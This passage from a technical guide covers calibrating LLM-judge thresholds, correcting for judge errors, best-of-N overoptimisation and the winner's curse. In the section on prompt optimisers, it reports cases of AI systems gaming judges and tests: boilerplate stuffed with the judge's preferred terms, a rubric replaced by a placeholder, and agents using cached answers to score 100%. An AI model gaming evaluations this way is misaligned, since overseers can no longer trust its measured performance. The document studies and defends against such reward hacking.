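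*Learn then Test* caps the share of teams whose true error rate exceeds the limit. With the same 300 labels, the same definition of an error and 95% confidence, it would permit only 21 errors, an observed rate of 7%. This stricter requirement is worthwhile when a single release depends on one threshold. Control on average may be enough for an operator who runs many filters or recalibrates often, because rates below the limit then tend to offset rates above it.

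Controlling the error rate on average also requires, unlike high-probability testing, that an output counted as an error remain one as the threshold loosens. This holds when an error is a wrong output that the filter accepts, because a looser filter still accepts it. It can fail for other parameters, such as steering strength, because the answer to a prompt may be harmful at strength 2 and harmless at strength 3. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the average error can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

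*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to count a prompt as an error at a given setting if it produces an error there or at any stricter setting. This restores the guarantee but can greatly overstate the error rate. If each of ten strengths ruins a different 2% of answers, the adjusted error rate at the last strength is 20%, while the actual rate is 2%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one labelled example has little effect on the error of the chosen setting. A procedure is stable if errors never disappear as the threshold loosens, but some other procedures are stable too, and the guarantee extends to them. For a short list of steering strengths, testing each one is simpler.

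### When no threshold can pass

Sometimes no amount of calibration data helps, because the model makes too many errors. Write μ for the error rate before filtering, L for the limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, and p for the share of outputs the system accepts. Accepted outputs can contribute at most L × p errors, and the rest at most 1 − p, if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ L × p + (1 − p), which rearranges to

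share not accepted ≥ (μ − L) / (1 − L)

If 24% of outputs are wrong and the limit is 10%, the system must withhold or escalate at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of outputs. At 10,000 outputs a day, reviewers would have at least 1,556 cases to handle. If there aren't enough reviewers, the tuner needs a better model or a higher limit.

The minimum is enough only if every output the filter rejects is wrong. Real filters also reject correct outputs, so they have to reject more. In Kotte's tests, a confidence score based on token probabilities was little better than guessing on most of the harder tasks. Self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree, performed best on seven of eight datasets.

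Kotte tried to certify, with 90% confidence, that the error rate was below a limit for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit. The six models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the limits ranged from 5% to 20%. He certified 51 combinations using Hoeffding's inequality and 80, or 11%, using the most powerful of the three methods he compared. Of those 80, 72 came from a group of 88 combinations whose errors varied little. In one such task, extracting data in JSON format, the models had an average error rate of 3%. At the other extreme, 80% of answers were wrong on NQ Open, an open-domain question-answering dataset, so a system with a 10% limit would have to withhold at least 78% of its answers.

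Over five random splits of the data, the most powerful method issued 409 certificates, and only one certified threshold exceeded its error limit on the test data. The guarantee allowed about 10% to do so, so the bounds are probably stricter than necessary.

When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs. Adjusting the thresholds online did no better. Every new dataset had an error rate of at least 40% before filtering, so meeting a 10% limit would have required withholding at least a third of the outputs. The tuner should therefore estimate μ on current outputs before calibrating.

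### Letting the judge supply the labels

When a judge labels the accepted outputs instead, the calculation has to allow for its false alarms and misses. The test that Feng and colleagues propose in *Noisy but Valid* compares the judged rate with the converted limit described earlier:

q = FPR + J × L

The tuner doesn't know q exactly, because the TPR and FPR come from a small labelled sample. Rewriting q as L × TPR + (1 − L) × FPR shows how errors in the two rates carry over. Squaring these weights and adding the sampling error of the judged rate gives

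SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ )

where n is the number of judged outputs and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the labelled sample. The test certifies the system if

judged rate < q − 1.645 × SE

because a system at the limit would score that low by chance only about 5% of the time.

Take a limit of 10%, a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.08, estimated from 300 random reference labels of which 30 are bad, and 5,000 judged outputs. Then q is 0.08 + 0.77 × 0.10, or 15.7%, and the three terms under the root are

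| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, from 5,000 outputs | 0.000026 | 9% |
| TPR, from 30 bad outputs | 0.000043 | 15% |
| FPR, from 270 good outputs | 0.000221 | 76% |

The standard error is 1.7 points, so the judged rate must fall below 15.7% minus 2.8 points, or 12.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula converts that to a true rate of (0.129 − 0.08)/0.77, or about 6.4%.

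The FPR matters more than the TPR because 90% of the outputs of a system at the limit are good. An error of one point in the FPR shifts q by 0.9 points, but the same error in the TPR shifts it by only 0.1. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would raise the required true rate only from 6.4% to 6.5%. Ten times as many reference labels would raise it to about 8.4%, and knowing the FPR and TPR exactly would raise it to 8.9%. Feng and colleagues call the difference from this last case the oracle gap.

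A test on the 300 labels alone certifies the system if fewer than about 7.2% of them are bad, and a test based on PPI++ certifies it if the estimated rate is below about 7.8%. Both require a smaller margin below the limit than the judge-based test does.

| Test | Certifies when its estimate of the true rate is below |
|---|---|
| Judge-based test | 6.4% |
| 300 reference labels alone | 7.2% |
| PPI++ | 7.8% |

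The judge-based test performs poorly because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate how many outputs are bad. In the example, 30 of 300 random labels are bad, which suggests a true rate of 10%. If the judged rate were just under 12.9%, the judge-based test would certify the system. A test using the labels alone would not, and neither would PPI++, which would estimate the true rate at about 8.6%. A system with a true rate of 6.4% would produce about 19 bad outputs in a sample of 300, and would produce 30 or more only about 1% of the time. A tuner who sees this conflict should collect more labels before release.

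Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than labels alone to certify a good system. For large samples and a true rate of R, it is

J² > [ L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / ( R(1 − R) )

At R = 6.4%, the judge in the example has a J² of 0.59, and the right-hand side is about 1.4. To meet the condition with the same TPR, its FPR would have to fall from 8% to about 2.5%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the true failure rate falls, so the judge must be very accurate when the system is very reliable.

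The experiments mostly agree with this analysis. Feng and colleagues tested simulated judges, classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and a chatbot's responses to unsafe requests, repeating each test 1,000 times. All the methods kept the rate of wrongful certifications near or below 5%. The judge-based test clearly outperformed labels alone when the judge had a high TPR and a low FPR. In simulations with a TPR of 0.95, the advantage was large at an FPR of 0.05 but disappeared at 0.50. PPI methods usually did better than the judge-based test, particularly with poor judges, though none matched a test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues recommend their approach mainly because it shows how good the judge is and whether a better one would help.

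Its 5% guarantee is also only approximate. The proof adds terms that shrink as the samples grow, and they may be substantial when the labelled sample contains few bad outputs. In one of Feng and colleagues' own examples, they estimated the judge's FPR at 53% from 25 labels, and the test certified a classifier whose true error rate was 41% against a limit of 30%. The judge had flagged only 45% of all outputs. A judge that is better than guessing can't flag a smaller share of all outputs than of good ones, so these two figures are inconsistent. Checking that the share of outputs flagged lies between the estimated FPR and TPR would have exposed the problem.

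The labels used to choose a judge should not also be used to estimate its accuracy. A tuner who tries five judges on the same 300 labeled outputs and keeps the best will tend to overestimate its accuracy, which is another case of the winner's curse.

### Treating judge verdicts as correct labels

A tuner may be tempted to run a threshold scan directly on the judge's verdicts. Whether this is safe depends on the judge's error rates. Setting the judged rate equal to the true rate gives a break-even point:

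break-even rate = FPR / (1 − J)

The judge overstates error rates below this rate and understates those above it. For the judge in the example, this rate is 0.08/0.23, or about 35%, so the judge overstates every error rate near 10%. A scan that used its verdicts would be safe but would reject almost every threshold. Even a threshold with a true error rate of 3% would have a judged rate of 10.3% and fail.

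A judge that rarely raises false alarms has the opposite problem. With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.01, its reported error rate matches the true rate at about 3% and is too low above that. At a true error rate of 12%, it would report 9.3%, and with enough verdicts a scan would certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the 10% limit.

If the tuner doesn't know these rates but can bound the judge's misses, a simple correction is available. Suppose that at most a share ε of accepted outputs are bad ones that the judge passes. Then

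true error rate ≤ judged error rate + ε

so, as with any bounded error, the tuner subtracts the bound from the limit. Only misses count towards ε, because false alarms add to the judged rate and make the test more cautious. With a limit of 10% and ε = 3%, the judged rate must stay below 7%. After observing 3%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,153 judge verdicts instead of 377 reference labels.

The same subtraction works for control on average, with ε as the share of all outputs that are bad, accepted and missed by the judge. These errors can be a larger share of accepted outputs than of all outputs. If the judge misses bad outputs amounting to 1% of the total and the filter accepts a fifth of outputs, all the misses could be among the accepted outputs and could make up 5% of them.

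Establishing ε also takes reference labels. Showing with 97.5% confidence that it is at most 3% requires labelling 122 accepted outputs and finding no misses. The test on the judged rate uses the other 2.5% of the allowed 5% chance of error, so the certificate still has 95% confidence. Yet about 67 labels would suffice to certify the threshold directly if 3% of them were errors. Bounding the judge's misses is therefore worthwhile only if the tuner can reuse the bound, for example at several thresholds or for repeated checks of the same system.

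### Why the filter should not grade itself

The judge's error rates on accepted outputs can be very different from its overall rates, and the difference is largest when the filter and the judge are the same model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches 80 of them, always misses the same 20, and never flags a good output. As a filter, it blocks the 80 and passes 920. If the same judge then grades those 920, it finds no bad outputs, although 20 of them, or 2.2%, are bad.

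Correcting for the judge's error rates doesn't help if the tuner measured those rates on all 1,000 outputs. On that full set, the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0, so when the judged error rate is zero, the corrected error rate is also zero. But the filter has already removed every bad output that this judge can detect, so the TPR among the accepted outputs is zero. Youden's J is also zero for these outputs, which means the verdicts contain no information about the remaining errors.

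A different judge helps to the extent that it misses different outputs from the filter. If its misses are unrelated to the filter's and its TPR is also 0.8, it will flag about 16 of the 20 bad outputs the filter missed, and dividing by 0.8 gives the true number, 20. If it also misses 10 of the 20 and catches only the other 10, the same correction gives 12.5 bad outputs, or 1.4%. The second judge may well miss many of the same outputs if it is the same model with a different prompt.

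The safest approach is to take reference labels from the accepted outputs. In this example, the tuner should expect six or seven bad outputs among 300 labeled ones. Seven would be few enough to certify a 5% limit, but not a 3% limit.

The same problem affects a threshold scan with judge labels, even when the filter is a separate model. A strict filter removes the obvious failures and leaves the convincing ones, which the judge is also more likely to miss. Each threshold accepts a different mix of outputs, so the judge's TPR and FPR can change with the threshold, which is a form of setting-dependent bias. The tuner needs to measure both rates among the accepted outputs, at least at the threshold they intend to use.

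### Escalating uncertain cases

Escalation thresholds can also be used to decide when to trust the judge. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap judge compares two answers and gives a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the system uses the verdict. Otherwise, the comparison goes to successively stronger judges, and if none of their scores is high enough, the system abstains and a person can decide. The aim is for people to agree with at least a stated share of the verdicts the system uses.

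The tuner calibrates the thresholds on a few hundred human preferences, with a strict-to-lax scan like the one above. For each judge, the tuner starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it, calculating an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people at each step and stopping when the bound exceeds the target. Later judges see only the comparisons that earlier ones were unsure about. These are probably harder than average, so a threshold calibrated on easy cases may be too lax for them.

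Escalation works well only if confidence reflects accuracy. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities judges assigned to their answers greatly overstated how often people agreed with them. They therefore simulate a group of annotators by asking the judge the same question five times, each time after showing it examples of a different person's preferences. The judge's confidence is the average probability across the five answers. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, this reduced the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 to 10 percentage points.

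They tested the full method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 human labels for calibration. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The guarantee allowed up to 10% of the runs to miss the target.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
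| GPT-4-turbo, laxest threshold with an observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A margin is necessary because, as the third row shows, a threshold that just met the target on the calibration data missed it on new data about half the time. Testing the thresholds raised the success rate to 90.8%, while the share of comparisons judged fell by only two points. Part of the difference may come from using three judges instead of one. The two cheaper judges, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, provided 57% of the verdicts. All three models are now old, and a stronger judge would probably leave fewer cases for people.

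The 90% target applies only to comparisons that the judges decide. Of 1,000 comparisons, the system would judge 557, with up to about 56 disagreements, and pass 443 to people. If people decide all 443 correctly, the error rate over the whole set is at most about 5.6%. A tuner whose limit applies to the whole set can use a looser threshold and send fewer comparisons to people. But Jung and colleagues found that the system tends to abstain where people disagree, so one reviewer's verdict on such a case may not match the majority's.

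### Thresholds from scores that vary between calls

Random error in a judge's scores can make an output pass the filter on one call and fail on the next, so calibration has to use scores computed the same way as in the live system. Suppose an output averages 70 on a 100-point scale, single scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 80. The output passes on about 16% of single calls. If the tuner calibrates with the average of five calls, the standard deviation drops to 4.5 and the output passes only about 1% of the time. A threshold that looks safe in calibration would then let through far more such outputs in a live system that uses one call.

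Chance also affects the threshold itself, since another calibration sample would give a somewhat different one. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, try to make thresholds more stable. They calibrate a gate that decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or escalate it, based on a score that needs no labels once the gate is in use. Their method divides the labelled answers into G batches and averages the errors in each batch with random weights. An alternative version uses bootstrap resampling within each batch. The threshold is the laxest one at which

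(sum of the batches' average errors + 1) / (G + 1) ≤ limit

On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, both versions kept the error rate within the limit. Random weights gave the most stable thresholds, and the bootstrap gave moderately more stable thresholds than ordinary conformal risk control.

Batching lowers the average observed error that the method allows, because the added 1 now counts as a whole batch. With a limit of 10% and 300 labels in 30 batches, that error can be at most 7%, compared with 9.7% when each label counts separately. The guarantee from Pang and colleagues also holds only on average, and it limits the share of all answers that are both released and wrong. If the system releases a quarter of its answers, a limit of 2% on that share permits an error rate of 8% among the answers users see.

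## When stronger optimisation makes the judge less accurate

Some deployment parameters set how strongly a system selects outputs for high judge scores. Examples are the number of candidates N in best-of-N sampling, the temperature in soft selection (which favours high-scoring candidates without always picking the top one), and the number of rounds in which an optimiser rewrites a prompt and keeps the best-scoring version. These parameters determine which of the judge's errors reach the user, because selecting for high scores also selects for outputs that the judge overrates. Scores that are unbiased on random outputs can therefore be far too high on the selected ones.

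### Why the judge overrates the winners

The winner's curse affects individual outputs as well as settings. Even if the judge's error averages zero over all candidates, its average is positive among the candidates the judge scores highest.

Suppose that for the candidates to one prompt, judge score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. If m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, then

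gain in quality = ρ × m(N)

A perfect judge would gain m(N), so ρ is the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves. In the best-of-4 benchmark, each judge's share was within about 6 points of its within-prompt correlation.

The table shows the gains for ρ = 0.5 when the judge's error is independent of quality. All gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

| N | m(N) | True gain | Gain according to the judge |
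|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 3.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 6.48 |

At any N, only a quarter of the gain in judge score is a real gain in quality. In general, the real share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Here, this ratio equals ρ².

As long as ρ is positive, more selection never lowers quality in this model, but going from N = 16 to N = 1,000 takes about 60 times as many candidates and less than doubles the gain. If quality falls as N grows, the errors must follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes.

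### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

One such pattern is a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If that chance falls as 1/x³, for example, errors above 20 are only eight times as rare as errors above 10. An extreme score then most likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selection can then become worthless. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

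Two other papers study how quality and error interact. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly assumes that quality and error are independent but includes a worst case where they are not. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. The table gives the conditions for the main results. These results apply to selecting every output that scores above a rising threshold, which best-of-N resembles when N is large.

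| Result from | Judge error | True quality | Average quality as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Jointly normal with quality, correlated or not | Varies more than the error | Rises without limit |
| Kwa and colleagues | Independent of quality; the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, tends to 0 | Finite mean, no upper limit | Rises without limit |
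| Kwa and colleagues | Independent of quality and subexponential | Finite mean; for some p > 1, t^p times the chance that quality exceeds t, divided by the chance that error does, tends to 0 | Returns to the average without selection |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Power-law tail, with the largest errors on poor outputs | Exponential | Falls to its minimum |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Mean zero and equal variance at every quality level, but a heavier tail for worse outputs | No lower limit | Falls without limit |

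Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it.

The last row is the most worrying for an audit. Its judge is unbiased and equally noisy at every level of quality, so a tuner who checked only the mean and variance of the judge's errors would find nothing wrong.

If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, mild selection can already be counterproductive. For uniformly distributed quality and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that this can happen when the selected share of candidates falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between judge score and true quality. Even at ρ = 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%, or roughly best-of-7.

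The gain can also be capped without heavy-tailed errors if the judge's error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the judge is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores go to these middling outputs when their errors are large and positive, so the quality of the selected outputs can't keep rising. The paper gives the limit as 0, the overall average. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling outputs need smaller errors to reach the same score, but the gain is capped either way.

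Heavy tails are probably not the main problem in practice. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't make arbitrarily large errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. They also examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They think dependence between error and quality is the more likely explanation for the declines seen in experiments.

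### A few outputs that fool the judge

The quality of the selected output can still decline when the judge's score is bounded. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs get the top score although their quality is two standard deviations below average. On all other outputs, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality. One of the overrated outputs is selected whenever the N candidates include any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

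| N | Winners that fool the judge | Average quality of winners | Average quality if no output fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.09 | 1.64 |

Quality peaks at 0.78 near N = 11 and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. At N = 64 the user would be better off with a random candidate. The audit described earlier could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 outputs contains no output that fools the judge 37% of the time.

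### Experiments with reward models

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score. The researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them to select responses. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

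gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is fairly flat there. If the peak is at N = 32, a tuner who picks N = 16 or N = 64 still gets about 98% of the maximum gain. N = 4 gives about 75%, and the gain disappears only near N = 60,000. Not every curve has this shape. In the example with fooling outputs, the gain is gone by N = 64, less than six times the best N.

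*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it explained 97–99% of the variation. Both studies treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so neither measures errors that the gold model shares with the reward model.

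Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because they have known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. To address this, the paper penalises unusual candidates. A second model learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a candidate loses points when that prediction is poor. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as N grew. The penalty could also lower the score of a good but unusual answer.

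### Choosing the strength of selection with HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the point where further selection starts to lower quality. For best-of-N it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs that have both a judge score and a true score.
2. Replace each judge score with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1.
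3. For each N, weight the outputs by N × u^(N−1), which is how much more often best-of-N returns such an output than a single draw does.
4. Choose the N at which the weighted average of the true scores stops rising.

At N = 16, an output at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 14, while one at the median has a weight of 0.0005.

The algorithm also tunes soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. The algorithm raises λ until higher scores are no longer associated with higher quality among the selected outputs.

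In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between judge score and quality for the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a second experiment, with trained reward models and a gold model, tuning N or λ found the peak whenever quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger. Where the reward model's scores always conflicted with the gold model's, the best choice was λ = 0, which means no selection.

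Those experiments had many true scores because a gold model had rated 12,600 responses to each prompt. A tuner who relies on experts has far fewer, and most of them carry almost no weight. Labels on M random outputs are roughly as informative as M × (2N − 1)/N² labels on winners, so 1,000 random labels are equivalent to about 120 at N = 16 and 31 at N = 64. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the true scores from an LLM judge or a stronger reward model. That makes sense for tuning a cheaper scorer, but if the judge itself selects the outputs, HedgeTune needs reference labels.

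The algorithm also relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N increases. The theorem covers any bounded relation between score and quality, which seems too broad. For example, suppose an output is good only if its score is between the 60th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th. Best-of-N then returns a good output 31% of the time at N = 1, 57% at N = 4, 29% at N = 25 and 63% at N = 100. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point could stop at the wrong one, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

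Soft selection alone seems to help only modestly. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with N fixed at 75. Good settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but selection that was too soft lost most of this gain. No single setting was best on both safety measures for every kind of scoring error.

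### When an optimiser rewrites the prompt

In prompt optimisation, each round starts from the previous winner, so later versions inherit whatever earlier ones did to please the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Its evidence comes from one team using a single family of models, with one run per result and mostly small test suites.

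In one case the judge compared an agent's reasoning with a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. An optimiser meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer parse the judge's answers, so it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser selected the broken prompt. In another case, agents found cached answers and scored 100% on a suite where they scored 68.1% without access to files.

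The team also tried to improve a judge of code quality by revising its prompt. At first, the judge's scores matched the reference for 25 of 54 repositories. Four revisions, with stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps, left the number between 23 and 25. In the sixth and last round, the judge had to write its reasoning before its score, and the matches rose to 28. The gain was small, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so this is weak evidence for any particular fix. The results do suggest that rewording a judge's instructions may achieve little.

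The team therefore added deterministic checks, fixed rules in ordinary code. Before the system applies a new prompt, a program limits the number of edits and added examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format still works. A language model also reviews each change but cannot overrule the program. The test suites include "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

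Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. In six, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the measured pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. There was no comparison run without the checks, so their total benefit is unknown.

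Fixed rules also can't correct a judge's values. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares what different remedies achieve in the example with 1% fooling outputs. We assume that a deterministic check removes 80% of the fooling outputs before selection, and that a second judge does not change how the other outputs rank.

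| Remedy | N | Winners that are fooling outputs | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 47% | −0.09 |
| Cap on N | 11 | 10% | 0.78 |
| Deterministic check | 64 | 12% | 1.20 |
| Lower of two judges' scores, failures correlated at 0.5 | 64 | 28% | 0.63 |
| Lower of two judges' scores, independent failures | 64 | 1% | 1.62 |

A cap is the simplest remedy and also saves generation costs, but it gives up about half of the quality that would be reached at N = 64 with a judge that lacked this weakness. The right cap depends on the model and the judge, so the tuner has to find it again when either changes. The deterministic check does better here because it targets the cause, but it only works against tricks that someone has thought of, and a prompt optimiser may find a new one.

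As in checking a filter, a second judge helps here only to the extent that it fails on different outputs from the first. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge also fails on about half of the outputs that the first fails on, which is why the fourth row is so much worse than the fifth.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Averaging k judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r multiplies the error variance by r + (1 − r)/k. With r = 0.5, three judges leave two thirds of the variance, and even a huge panel leaves about half. An average is also easy to exploit, since one fooled judge that gives 100 instead of 20 raises the mean of three by about 27 points.

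A second judge can instead be used only to rate the winners, not to select them. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, the true gain at N = 16 is 0.88, but the selecting judge measures 3.53. An equally noisy second judge with unrelated errors would measure 0.88 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it would measure 2.21 on average, two and a half times the true gain. If the first judge's score keeps rising while the second's stalls or falls, the tuner should suspect overoptimisation, but agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that there is none. The second judge also stops being independent once the tuner starts choosing settings by its scores.

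Of these remedies, only reference labels on the winners measure the quality users will get. In the example, 30 labelled winners at N = 64 would include about 14 outputs that fool the judge, whereas 30 random outputs would have a 74% chance of including none. Labelled winners are therefore much better than a random sample for choosing N, but estimating the judge's overall error rates still requires a random sample.

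The tuner can generate 64 candidates for each of 100 prompts, treat the first 4 and the first 16 as smaller pools, and collect a label for the judge's top choice in each pool. This compares three values of N on the same prompts and takes at most 300 labels, or fewer if the same candidate wins in more than one pool. If the labels reveal a weakness in the judge and the tuner corrects it, the new winners need labels too, because selection will then favour the judge's remaining errors.

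## Checking the chosen setting before and after release

The score of the setting that wins a search is usually too high, because luck helped the setting win. A final check has to correct for that luck and test whether the judge was biased towards the setting. The result can go out of date after release, because the judge, the model and the users may all change.

### How much of the winning score is luck

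Suppose a tuner scores 16 settings on 100 prompts each. In the search example, a single judge score had a variance of 500, so each setting's mean has a standard error of √(500/100), or about 2.2 points. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the 16 means lies on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value (1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws):

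expected overstatement = 1.77 × 2.2 ≈ 4 points

The tuner would report a gain of 4 points from a parameter that makes no difference. Using four times as many prompts would halve the overstatement.

Testing settings on the same prompts reduces the winner's curse because the settings share part of their error. In the search example, shared prompt difficulty made up 350 of the 500 in variance and does not affect which setting wins. The other 150 gives a standard error of 1.2 points, which reduces the overstatement to 2.2 points. The shared error still makes the winner's score uncertain, but does not inflate it on average.

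The overstatement is smaller still when the parameter is smooth. Steering strengths of 4.0 and 4.1 produce similar text, so the judge tends to make similar errors on both. If the 16 strengths formed four groups with identical errors within each group, the winner would be the best of 4 draws instead of 16, and the overstatement would be 1.03 × 1.2, or about 1.2 points.

Real differences between settings also reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated it for three options whose true values are equally spaced. When the options are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With a spacing of one standard error, the best option wins 73% of the time and the overstatement is 0.54 standard errors. With a spacing of two, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (These numbers correct an earlier table, which gave an overstatement of only 0.22 for a spacing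 of one.) The winner's curse is therefore worst among near-equal settings, where a wrong choice does little harm but most of the reported gain may be luck.

### Shrinking the winner's lead

The usual correction comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proposed treating each option's estimated value as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior expectation. If all settings have equally large errors, and both the errors and the true values follow normal distributions, the correction is

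corrected value = average + h × (score − average)

with h = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s² is the variance of the true values across settings, and e² is the variance of the error specific to each setting. The tuner can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the observed scores.

Suppose the 16 means have an average of 66 and a variance of 6, and e² is 1.5. Then s² is 4.5 and h is 0.75, so a winning score of 70 shrinks to 69. If the observed variance were only 1.5, noise could explain all of it, so h would be zero and the best estimate for every setting would be 66.

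Shrinkage changes the order of settings only if some scores are noisier than others. A setting that scored 71 on 25 prompts has an e² of 6, so its h is 0.43 and its corrected value is 68.1. This puts it below the setting that scored 70 on 100 prompts.

The formula treats the settings as random draws around a common average, which is wrong for a steering strength tested from 0 to 10. The very poor results at the extremes would make s² large and h close to 1, so the scores of the leading strengths would hardly shrink. Calculating h from the leading candidates alone is better, as is shrinking each score towards a curve fitted through its neighbours, as a Gaussian process does. Neither version corrects judge bias or an error that all settings share.

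### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect on models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored the new versions on a fixed selection set and kept the best if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang then compared the selection score with accuracy on 600 other questions.

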